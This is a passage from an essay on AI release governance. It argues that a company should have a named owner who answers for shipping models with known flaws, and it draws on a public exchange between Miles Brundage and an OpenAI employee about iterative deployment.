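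Robinson is right that a rule cannot make people willing to use it. But improving the culture has no obvious owner either, and every team can agree that it should be done while waiting for the others to change. A named owner makes the culture easier to examine, because outsiders can ask how often she delayed a launch and what happened to her when she did.

The reaction to Robinson's essay shows where a named owner would help most. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, regretted having helped to popularise *iterative deployment*, the practice of releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them. An OpenAI employee known as "roon" replied that the practice had been a massive success because it had taught the industry about the dangers. But Brundage was objecting only to companies shipping models with flaws they already knew about, when doing so speeds up releases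 without speeding up learning. A company with a named owner could still release such a model, but the owner would have to record that she knew of the flaw, when she would fix it, and what she expected to learn from the release.
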